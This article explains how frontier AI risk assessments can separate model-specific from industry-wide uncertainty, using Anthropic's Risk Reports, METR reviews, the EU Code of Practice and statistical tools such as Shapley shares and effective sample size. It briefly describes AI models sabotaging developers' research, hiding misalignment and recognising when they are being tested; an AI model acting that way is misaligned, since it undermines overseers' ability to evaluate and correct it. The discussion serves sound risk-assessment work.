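# Separating model-specific from industry-wide uncertainty in frontier AI risk assessments

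## Two ways a risk assessment can be wrong

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or it might act against its developer's intentions. The companies and some outside bodies therefore write risk assessments, which estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe and give the reasons for the estimate.

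Part of the uncertainty in every such estimate is specific to the model under assessment. Another part comes from what frontier developers have in common, such as overlapping training data, similar tests and commercial pressure to release quickly. These shared factors can make the assessments of rival models wrong as well. Portfolio managers and reliability engineers have long had methods for separating the two parts, but AI assessors have no standard procedure for doing so.

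### Who assesses a frontier model, and what the assessment contains

Developers usually assess the risks of their own models, under policies they wrote themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the independent AI evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET (2025), a developer following the Code identifies the risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and compares the estimates with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

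The resulting documents differ in form, but most have the same main parts. A threat model describes a plausible route from the AI model to a catastrophe. Capability tests measure whether the model could do what the route requires, and behaviour tests examine what it tends to do when it has the chance. The document then describes safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model, and gives an overall judgement, normally in words. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) weighed capabilities, behavioural traits and safeguards together and judged the risk of sabotage by the model "very low, but not completely negligible".

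The choice of threat models limits which risks an assessment can find. The most common threat models in METR's inventory are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only two of the twelve policies, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, list manipulation of people as a threat. If manipulation turned out to be a serious route to catastrophe, the other ten companies would all have missed it.

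The section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case from eight numbered claims. One is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Part of the support for that claim is specific to Anthropic, namely its experience with its earlier models and the training processes behind its current ones. But the limitations include worries that any frontier developer could have. Capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might be more common than the company believes. Readers who want to know how far the report's errors would extend to OpenAI's or Google's models have to separate the company-specific items from the shared ones themselves.

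Outside reviewers check some of this work and have found faults. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but METR (2026) concluded that the argument did not adequately support that rating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

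The value of a second opinion depends on where its evidence comes from. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on background about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. A reviewer in that position can catch bad reasoning more easily than an error in the scores, because it has mostly the same scores as the developer.

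### A broken filter and a misleading test

Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment contained the first kind of error. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the assessment. It later raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the rating did not rise above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The error concerned Anthropic's own safeguards and gave no direct evidence about those of other companies.

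Now suppose that five developers all measure biological risk with the same exam questions, which test textbook recall when the real obstacle for a would-be attacker is laboratory skill. A model that is mediocre at exams but excellent at coaching laboratory work would pass as safe at all five companies. Each company could run the test flawlessly and have a colleague repeat it, and the five results would still agree with one another while underestimating the risk.

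*Model-specific uncertainty* is doubt about one model's risk that would remain even if the assessor knew everything common to the industry. An example is doubt about whether a particular company has left a filter switched off. The counterpart in finance is idiosyncratic risk. *Industry-wide uncertainty* is doubt about causes that affect many developers' models at once, so that errors in their assessments are correlated. An example is doubt about whether exam questions measure biological danger. The cause or unknown quantity behind industry-wide uncertainty, here the validity of the test, is called a *common factor*.

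A rough way to tell whether a doubt is model-specific or industry-wide is to ask whether resolving it for one developer should change the estimate for another. Learning that the exam is invalid should change all five estimates, but Anthropic's filter gap should change the estimate for Google's models much less.

An error at one company probably still has some bearing on the risk from others, because they may also use contractors and exempt them from filtering for the same convenience. If they do, the error partly reflects an industry habit. Many real doubts are partly model-specific and partly industry-wide, so an assessor has to divide each one between the two categories.

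### Probability, variance and correlation

Three terms from statistics make the division more exact. A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. An insurer can estimate the probability of a common event, such as a car accident, by counting past cases. Nobody can do this for catastrophes caused by frontier AI models, so in this field a probability mostly expresses a degree of belief based on the available evidence.

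*Variance* measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Two commutes may both average 30 minutes, but one always takes between 29 and 31 minutes while the other takes anywhere from 10 to 50. The second has the larger variance, which can't be seen from the average alone.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in August 2026, but wrote that it was less confident in this assessment than in its earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Someone who read only the word "low" would not learn how uncertain the rating was. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models in general are getting harder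 to measure.

*Correlation* is the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. The travel times of two commuters who take the same train have a correlation near 1, because the same delays affect both. The correlation is near 0 if the commuters live in different countries, and negative if a bridge closure moves traffic from one commuter's road to the other's.

Correlation between errors matters when an assessor combines several estimates. If ten assessments contain unrelated errors, some will be too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel in the average. Averaging does not remove an error that all ten share, so in that case their agreement provides little more evidence than a single assessment would.

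Uncertainty can also be divided by its source, which is either chance or lack of knowledge. Engineers call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, whether the next one gets through is a matter of chance, and further study of the filter will not settle it. Whether the filter really stops 99 in 100, or only 90, is a matter of lack of knowledge, which more testing can reduce. Both kinds of uncertainty can be model-specific or industry-wide. For example, a burglar's luck at one developer's data centre is chance and concerns that developer. The date on which someone discovers a security flaw in a cloud service that several developers use is also largely chance, but it concerns all of them.

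### Failing together and being wrong together

People often confuse the claim that several models will fail at the same time with the claim that several assessors are mistaken about the same unknown. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose two developers rent computers from the same cloud company, and everyone knows from long records that a major outage has a 2% chance of happening in any year. When an outage comes, both services stop together, but both developers' risk assessors were still right to put the chance at 2%.

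For the opposite case, suppose that nothing physical connects two models, and that each has the same yearly chance of causing a serious incident. That chance is 1% if the industry's test method works and 10% if it does not. The assessors give each possibility even odds, so they estimate a 5.5% risk for each model. If the method works, an incident at one company does not make an incident at the other more likely, and the same is true if the method is faulty. But if it is faulty, both assessors have estimated the risk at about half its true size.

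This shared ignorance also changes the probability the assessors should assign to incidents at both companies in one year. That probability is 0.01% in the good world and 1% in the bad world, which averages to about 0.5%. Multiplying 5.5% by 5.5% gives about 0.3%, which is too low. An incident at the first company should raise the estimate for the second from 5.5% to roughly 9%, because it is evidence that the test method both companies use is faulty.

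The two problems need different remedies. A developer can guard against the outage by renting a second set of computers elsewhere, and further research into outages would change little. Extra computers would not help with the doubtful test method, which needs research to find out whether it works. An assessor who writes only that two models' risks "are correlated" has not told the reader which remedy is needed.

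### Concentration and correlation in the Zurich and St. Gallen study

Insurers have a financial interest in the question because an insurer would become insolvent if all its customers claimed at once. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how AI failures could spread among the businesses that use AI. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the study's central distinction between concentration and correlation. *Concentration* arises when many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. *Correlation*, in the study's sense, arises when separate systems have similar data, architecture or decision logic and fail in similar ways, without a common supplier or an outage.

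The researchers illustrate concentration with an example from outside AI, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024. A company can, with effort, discover such a dependency in advance by tracing its suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers. Tracing suppliers doesn't reveal correlation. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the pattern may show only once complaints, losses or lawsuits pile up at different companies. Until then the systems keep running, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that two organisations with different AI products could be making much the same bad decisions.

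The study treats concentration and correlation as separate mechanisms, although concentration also produces correlation in the statistical sense, since a supplier's outage makes its customers' losses rise together. Both mechanisms are common factors, and doubt about either is industry-wide uncertainty. They differ in how an assessor would look for them. Finding concentration would involve mapping suppliers, while finding correlation would involve comparing how the systems themselves behave.

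The researchers also sort AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how far losses could spread. The second zone holds risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once, such as the cloud outage. The third holds errors that are hard to understand, where liability or the path to a decision is unclear. The fourth holds risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance. The scheme is mainly useful to an assessor of frontier models because it separates the chance that many companies fail together from a lack of knowledge about the risk.

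The study is weaker as evidence. The St. Gallen researchers conducted 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Interviews can show what experienced people worry about and how they reason, but not how often separate AI systems fail in the same way. Netzwoche notes that the four-zone model does not include failure probabilities. The study also covers only business losses, and finding out whether the same mechanisms operate in catastrophic risk from frontier models would require measurements on the models themselves.

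### What "systemic risk" means in European law

The word "systemic" is easily confused with "systematic" here. In the fourth of the Zurich and St. Gallen zones, "systemic" has roughly its ordinary meaning, describing harm that spreads through a whole system. In finance, "systematic" describes the part of an investment's risk that moves with the whole market and that an investor cannot remove by buying more kinds of shares. This second meaning is close to industry-wide uncertainty.

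The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a legal category for highly capable models. According to CSET, as of July 2025 a general-purpose model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under the Code of Practice, the developer of such a model must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. None of this depends on a link between one developer's model and another's, so a model above the threshold would carry "systemic risk" in the Act's sense even if no other company had one. When a developer declares under the Code that its model's systemic risks are acceptable, the declaration covers only that model and does not address whether rivals relied on the same faulty test.

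## Deciding whose risk the assessment measures

An assessor has to decide whose risk an estimate describes before judging how much of the uncertainty is industry-wide. The estimate could cover one model, everything one company does, or all frontier developers together. The assessor also has to choose a baseline, which could be a world with no such models or the current world, where rivals' models are already on sale. A flaw in a test that every developer uses can be the largest influence on one of the resulting estimates and have no effect on another.

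### One model, one company or the whole industry

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, mainly about that model's capabilities and behaviour. That scope is sensible for a release decision, but some risks come from how the company operates rather than from any one model. For example, the filters on contractors' chats were missing for eleven months, whichever model the contractors were using, because of a mistake in how Anthropic ran its service.

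Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, but most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. For two of the four threats, the only argument it gave about the other models was that they were weaker. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the company-wide scope and calls for a new report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

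*Ecosystem risk* is the combined risk from all developers' models. This is the risk the public faces, but no company is well placed to estimate it, since each knows its own safeguards far better than its rivals'. Adding up the companies' reports would not give the total either, because two companies could both count the same risk, or each could leave it to the other. For example, one of the eight sabotage routes in Anthropic's February report is that its model undermines research at another AI developer while working there.

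### Five developers and one attacker

*Absolute risk* is the risk a model poses with its safeguards in place, regardless of what other developers do. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose five developers offer models that would help an attacker equally well. The yearly chance of an attack is 2% if at least one of the models is available and 0.5% if none is, so together the five add 1.5 percentage points. If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use another and the chance would stay at 2%, so that developer's marginal risk is zero. The same is true of the other four. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that it adds no risk, even though the five together make an attack four times as likely.

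Adding up absolute risks also gives the wrong total. Any one of these models, alone on the market, would raise the chance from 0.5% to 2%, so each has an absolute risk of 1.5 percentage points. The sum over five developers is 7.5 points, five times the real total of 1.5.

### Dividing the total between developers

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published a method in 1953 for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. In the example, it begins with no developers on the market and adds them one at a time, noting how much the risk rises as each arrives. The calculation covers every possible order of arrival, and a developer's share is its average contribution over all of them. In symbols, the share of developer *i* is

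φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S + i) − v(S)]

where *n* is the number of developers, *S* is the group that arrived before *i*, *v(S)* is the risk which that group adds, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders.

Here the first developer to arrive adds 1.5 points and the other four add nothing. Each developer comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its share is 24/120 of 1.5 points, or 0.3 points. The five shares add up to the true total.

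Shapley shares also distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which marginal risk may fail to do. Suppose an attacker can get past the safeguards of only two of the five companies. If either one were removed, the attacker could still use the other's model, so all five have a marginal risk of zero. The Shapley method assigns 0.75 points to each of the two careless companies and nothing to the other three.

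The method has serious limits, though, because it divides up responsibility and does not predict what would happen if a developer withdrew. If a developer with a share of 0.3 points left the market, the risk would not fall. The shares also depend on the number of companies. With fifteen interchangeable developers instead of five, each share falls to 0.1 points while the public faces the same risk. A regulator that allowed any share below 0.2 points would reject every developer in the market of five and accept every developer in the market of fifteen. Two of the original five could also cut their combined share from 0.6 to 0.375 points by merging, without reducing the risk.

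The calculation also requires an estimate of the risk for every possible combination of developers. Five developers have 32 combinations, counting the empty one, and nobody has reliable figures for even a few of them. Economists have used Shapley's method to divide costs such as those of airport runways, where the figures are available, but its use for catastrophic risk from AI is only a proposal.

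### What a shared error does to each number

Suppose all five developers rely on the flawed biology exam from the earlier example, and the true chance of an attack with a model available is 5%, not 2%. Or suppose the tests were right, but four of the developers improve their safeguards so much that their models no longer help attackers. The table shows the added yearly risk, in percentage points, for the fifth developer and for the industry.

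| Measure | Original example | Shared tests understated the danger | Four rivals fix their safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk of the fifth developer | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Marginal risk of the fifth developer | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley share of the fifth developer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Ecosystem risk | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The shared testing error triples every figure except marginal risk, which stays at zero. An assessor who reports only marginal risk could therefore conclude that test validity hardly matters. But marginal risk is very sensitive to what four other companies do, which the assessor doesn't control. If there is a 10% chance that all four have fixed their safeguards, the expected marginal risk is 0.15 points rather than zero. The marginal figure is therefore still subject to industry-wide uncertainty, but that uncertainty is now mostly about what competitors do.

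This reasoning assumes that an attacker could use one model in place of another. Models are much less interchangeable when the risk is that a model sabotages the company using it. In its February report, Anthropic expected a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from the use of its models inside Anthropic. If Claude were absent, a rival's model would not corrupt Anthropic's safety research instead. Absolute and marginal risk are therefore nearly the same for this threat, and a developer can't reasonably use its rivals to excuse it.

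The number of companies also matters more here. If five developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophic sabotage, from unrelated causes, the chance of at least one case is about 0.5%. If a single shared training flaw causes all of the risk, that chance is only 0.1%, but any sabotage would affect all five in the same year. So an assessor should choose the measure separately for each threat, and state how far rivals' models could substitute for the assessed model.

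### How Anthropic's policy treats risk from rivals

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy aimed to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same, but it contained an exception. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

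Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made the exception much more central. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic planned strong safeguards under the old policy and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which developers acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. The total risk depends on all of them. If one pauses to build better safeguards while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence the others. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen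 but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-resourced team create new biological weapons, the policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop even hostile states from stealing a model. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, extend them to more kinds of dangerous use, and share what it learns about specific threats with policymakers.

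Anthropic still has to analyse absolute risk, defined as the risk left after its safeguards, for every threat. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic determines that the industry-wide absolute risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

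Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

These are useful checks, but Anthropic decides for itself whether industry-wide risk is high and whether its own argument relies on marginal risk. Relying on marginal risk does not by itself require an outside review, which becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model able to automate AI research, or when the trust asks for one. The comparison with competitors may also be based on limited evidence. When discussing its separate commitments about competitors, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell what situation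 they are in.

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. People often disagree about whether those risks are unavoidable.

### The February and August 2026 Risk Reports

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from four threats. It called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Each time, it added in almost identical words that the rating held for both marginal and absolute risk.

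That report used "absolute" differently from version 3.4 of the policy. In the report, it meant the level of risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two definitions give the same answer for interchangeable models, which is 1.5 points in the five-developer example. For sabotage inside the developers, the February definition would give 0.5% in the calculation above, and the July definition would give 0.1%. A rating of "very low" may be broad enough to cover both, but readers can't check this because the ratings have no numbers.

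The February definition assumes that every developer behaves as Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't make itself look safe by comparison with a careless rival. But if its real rivals have weaker safeguards, the actual ecosystem risk could be considerably higher, and neither of the February measures would show it.

Outside reviewers can check only part of such a claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the "very low" rating inadequately supported. It summarises the claim as one about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic had also extended the rating to a whole industry of similar developers, a larger claim that needs more evidence.

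In February, Anthropic judged absolute risk to be low for every threat, so it did not need to use marginal risk as a justification. It did include a section on the benefits of its own work, such as safety research and advice to policymakers, and wrote that its argument might have to rely more on this section if risks increased.

Anthropic also listed ways it might be speeding up its rivals. They could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (*distillation*) or learn from leaked trade secrets. Anthropic's commercial success could attract more investment to the field, and its orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more of it. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. It also noted that faster progress might reduce some dangers, for instance by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

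This complicates marginal risk, which usually takes the rivals' models as given. Suppose the other four developers in the example could build their models only by distilling the first one's. After they do, the first developer's marginal risk is zero. But if it had never released its model, none of the 1.5 points of risk would exist. The estimate therefore depends on whether the assessor measures marginal risk before or after the release, and a developer that waits until its rivals have caught up will always get the lower estimate.

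The August report, which covers the period to 15 July according to The Next Web, again deals with both kinds of risk. The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the section on this threat as more formalised than the other two. The section starts from the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent, which is an absolute measure for one company. thezvi accepts the formula as accounting but doubts that anyone could calculate the sum.

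In its August report, Anthropic again discusses the acceleration of rivals. thezvi suggests that rivals also speed up because companies push harder when they are behind, which appears to have had a large effect on OpenAI. Anthropic concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi sees some merit in the benefits it lists, including support for safety legislation and the delayed release of one powerful model, but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about its own case. This objection matters more if absolute risk rises, because the decision to continue will then depend more heavily on those benefits.

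### Baselines at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers also take their rivals' behaviour into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

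The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, and every developer in the five-company example would pass it. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival partly protects against a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum standard for the others.

Google DeepMind's version is less specific. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework presented certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some companies adopted them. The company wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction between company plans and industry-wide recommendations a year later, but added extra reporting and approvals for cases that rely on marginal risk.

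Meta built the comparison into its danger threshold. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an attacker could do the same with a competitor's model, Meta's would not seem to meet that condition. Under a strict reading, none of the five developers' models in the example would reach the highest level, so none would need an exception or special approval.

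Thresholds like this have a further problem if the baseline moves forward each year. If ten successive models each add 0.15 points of risk compared with what was already available, every step looks small, but together they add 1.5 points. A fixed baseline avoids this because the tenth model would show the full increase. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The drawback is that an increase measured from a fixed baseline includes the effects of other developers' work, so it doesn't measure what would change if this one company stopped.

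### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice mostly addresses the absolute risk of individual models, but a few provisions cover what developers have in common. Measure 3.1 calls for developers to gather "model-independent information" about each risk, from sources such as scientific literature, past incidents, market analysis, forecasts and expert interviews. Evidence about a common factor would naturally go here. If five developers commission studies of how much a lack of laboratory skill limits would-be attackers, all five studies are relevant to every model.

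The Code leaves each developer to collect this information and apply it to its own model. Five developers could consult the same few experts and cite one another's reports, and a regulator might then count one opinion as five independent ones. A simple remedy would be for each developer to list its sources in a form that lets the regulator find the overlap.

Developers also have to estimate when they expect a model to reach a higher risk tier than any of their earlier ones. They may consider combined forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. Like any average, a pooled forecast keeps the errors that all the companies share, and if they all adopt it, their remaining errors could become more alike.

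The Code also reduces the need for independent external testing of a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. A model qualifies only if, among other things, its developer has no reason to foresee materially different dangers and it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This saves effort where little has changed. But if the earlier assessment was wrong, the error carries over to the new model's assessment, and the shortcut removes an outside check that might have caught it. A benchmark that misses an important difference between two models would also make them look similar when they are not. An assessor who uses the shortcut should therefore record which conclusions came from the earlier assessment, and reopen all of them if one proves false.

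### Whether low marginal risk justifies going ahead

In the five-developer example, a company that withdraws gives up its income and influence, but the chance of an attack remains 2%. If the company was more careful than the others, or did useful safety research, its withdrawal could make matters worse. A board that wants to know what its own decision will change therefore needs an estimate of marginal risk, not just absolute risk.

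One objection is that all five boards can reason in the same way. Each could calculate its own model's risk correctly and approve it, and the public would still face a total risk that nobody approved. Anthropic's response is to make the total visible. It must acknowledge when absolute risk is high, so it can't publish only the small marginal figure. It must also report on its advocacy, a requirement meant to push towards rules that bind everyone.

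Williams and Freund are only partly persuaded by this. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending deployment would have nearly the effect of a pause, which would be a credible signal and might prompt governments to act. They also think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation. But they think Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused under the old policy, so the loss may be smaller than it looks.

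Incentives are also a problem, because a company that may continue only if its marginal risk is small has a reason to find that it is small. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the old exception to continue, it would have been tempted to understate the increase in risk. They prefer the new arrangement because it lets the company be more honest about what it will do. The temptation remains, however, because marginal risk can still help justify a decision and Anthropic still writes the analysis. The board and the trust can question the analysis, but they would largely depend on the company for information about its rivals.

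The disagreement arises partly because developers and regulators have different powers. In the example, a single developer can't lower the risk at all, but a regulator with authority over all five can lower it from 2% to 0.5%. The regulator should therefore look at ecosystem risk and ignore the zero for each developer. It would have to reach every developer, since removing only four of the five wouldn't lower the risk.

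Between these two extremes, a company can promise to withdraw if the other four do. It gives up nothing while they stay, and if they leave, its withdrawal removes the whole 1.5 points. The promise is meaningful only if the company can verify what the others have done and its risk assessment gives the marginal figure both while at least one rival remains (zero) and when none does (1.5 points).

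## Writing risk as a shared part and a model-specific part

After choosing whose risk to measure, an assessor's next step is to express it in a way that separates causes common to all developers from those specific to one. Investors make a similar distinction with shares. A recession lowers almost every company's share price, while a factory fire lowers the price of one. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists developed formulas to separate the two effects, and bank regulators now rely on later versions of them. Using these formulas for catastrophic AI risk is still a proposal, and some of the conditions that make them work in finance are missing.

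### Sixty railway securities

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, argued that the law of large numbers, by which chance variations cancel out over many cases, does not apply to a portfolio of securities because their returns are too closely related. He was rejecting an old rule that investors should spread their money over all the securities with the highest expected return, which was supposed to bring the actual return close to the expected one. Sixty different railway securities, he wrote, are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size that also includes utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Ten AI risk assessments that all rely on one exam have a similar problem, since a flaw in the exam would affect all ten.

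Markowitz's method requires an estimate of how every pair of securities moves together. For 100 securities that means 4,950 pairs, plus 100 variances and 100 expected returns. Sharpe (1963), in *A Simplified Model for Portfolio Analysis*, cut the work by relating each security to a common index instead of to every other security. In modern notation,

Rᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢM + εᵢ

where *Rᵢ* is the return on security *i*, *M* is the return on the market, *αᵢ* is a constant and *βᵢ* measures how strongly the security responds to the market. The last term, *εᵢ*, is the security's own movement, which has no relation to the market or to the other securities' own movements. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to lose 15% when the market loses 10%. The 5,150 estimates for 100 securities shrink to 302, and Sharpe's preliminary evidence was that the results stayed nearly the same.

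The variance of the return splits in the same way:

Var(Rᵢ) = βᵢ² Var(M) + Var(εᵢ)

An investor who holds small amounts of many shares can make the ε part of the portfolio's variance negligible, but not the market part.

To use this for AI, let *Rᵢ* be the error in developer *i*'s risk assessment, and let *M* be the error caused by an exam that all the developers use. A developer that relies entirely on the exam has a β of 1. One that gives half the weight to its own laboratory trials has a β of 0.5, and so takes on a quarter of the shared variance. Because the shared error can affect some assessments much more than others, an assessor should estimate β for each.

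*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk over time, divides the risk of a single system among its datasets, its hardware and the model itself. Dividing risk by component does not separate the model-specific part from the shared part, because a fault in a dataset could be model-specific or industry-wide, depending on how many companies trained on it.

### How much averaging removes

Suppose an assessor averages *n* estimates whose errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). The variance of the sum contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. An average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*²:

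Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/*n* shrinks towards zero as the assessor adds estimates, but ρσ² stays the same. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for trading agents built on language models and calls ρσ² the floor. The paper leaves open whether the effects it reports occur outside financial markets.

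If each estimate is typically off by 2 percentage points, σ² is 4. With a ρ of 0.25, averaging ten estimates leaves a variance of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, or a typical error of about 1.1 points. Averaging a hundred estimates only reduces the error to 1.0. If the errors were unrelated, averaging ten estimates would reduce it to 0.6.

The *effective number* is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ²/*n*_eff equal to the variance above gives

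n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.25, ten estimates are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9. However many estimates there are, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 4 here. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish applied it in 1965 to samples of people who tend to answer alike. Researchers have recently applied it to language models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds that ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds that nine are equivalent to about two.

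When ρ is close to 1, the effective number of estimates is close to 1, however many there are. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a firm whose AI agents all run on the same base model is in this situation. The firm should add up the agents' possible losses with no reduction for diversification.

The effective number describes the variance of a plain average only if all the errors have equal variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains. It also depends on the average correlation alone, so it can hide important differences in how the correlation is distributed. For example, if ten assessments have an average correlation of 0.2, every pair might have a correlation of 0.2, or five of the assessments might be near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 among themselves while the other five are uncorrelated with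 any of the others. The formula gives 3.6 in both cases. But in the second case the assessor can discard four of the near-copies and average the remaining six, whose effective number is 6 because they are independent. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors shared by most judges and errors concentrated in a small group call for different ways of combining the votes.

### The law of total variance

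Sharpe's equation assumes a straight-line response to the common factor. The *law of total variance* needs no such assumption:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | M)] + Var(E[X | M])

Here *X* is any uncertain quantity, such as the true risk of one model, and *M* is again the common factor. *E* stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given", so E[X | M] is the best estimate of *X* for someone who knows *M*.

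To calculate the model-specific uncertainty, E[Var(X | M)], an assessor works out how uncertain the model's risk would still be in each possible state of the common factor, then averages the results. The industry-wide uncertainty, Var(E[X | M]), measures how much the best estimate of that risk varies from one state to another.

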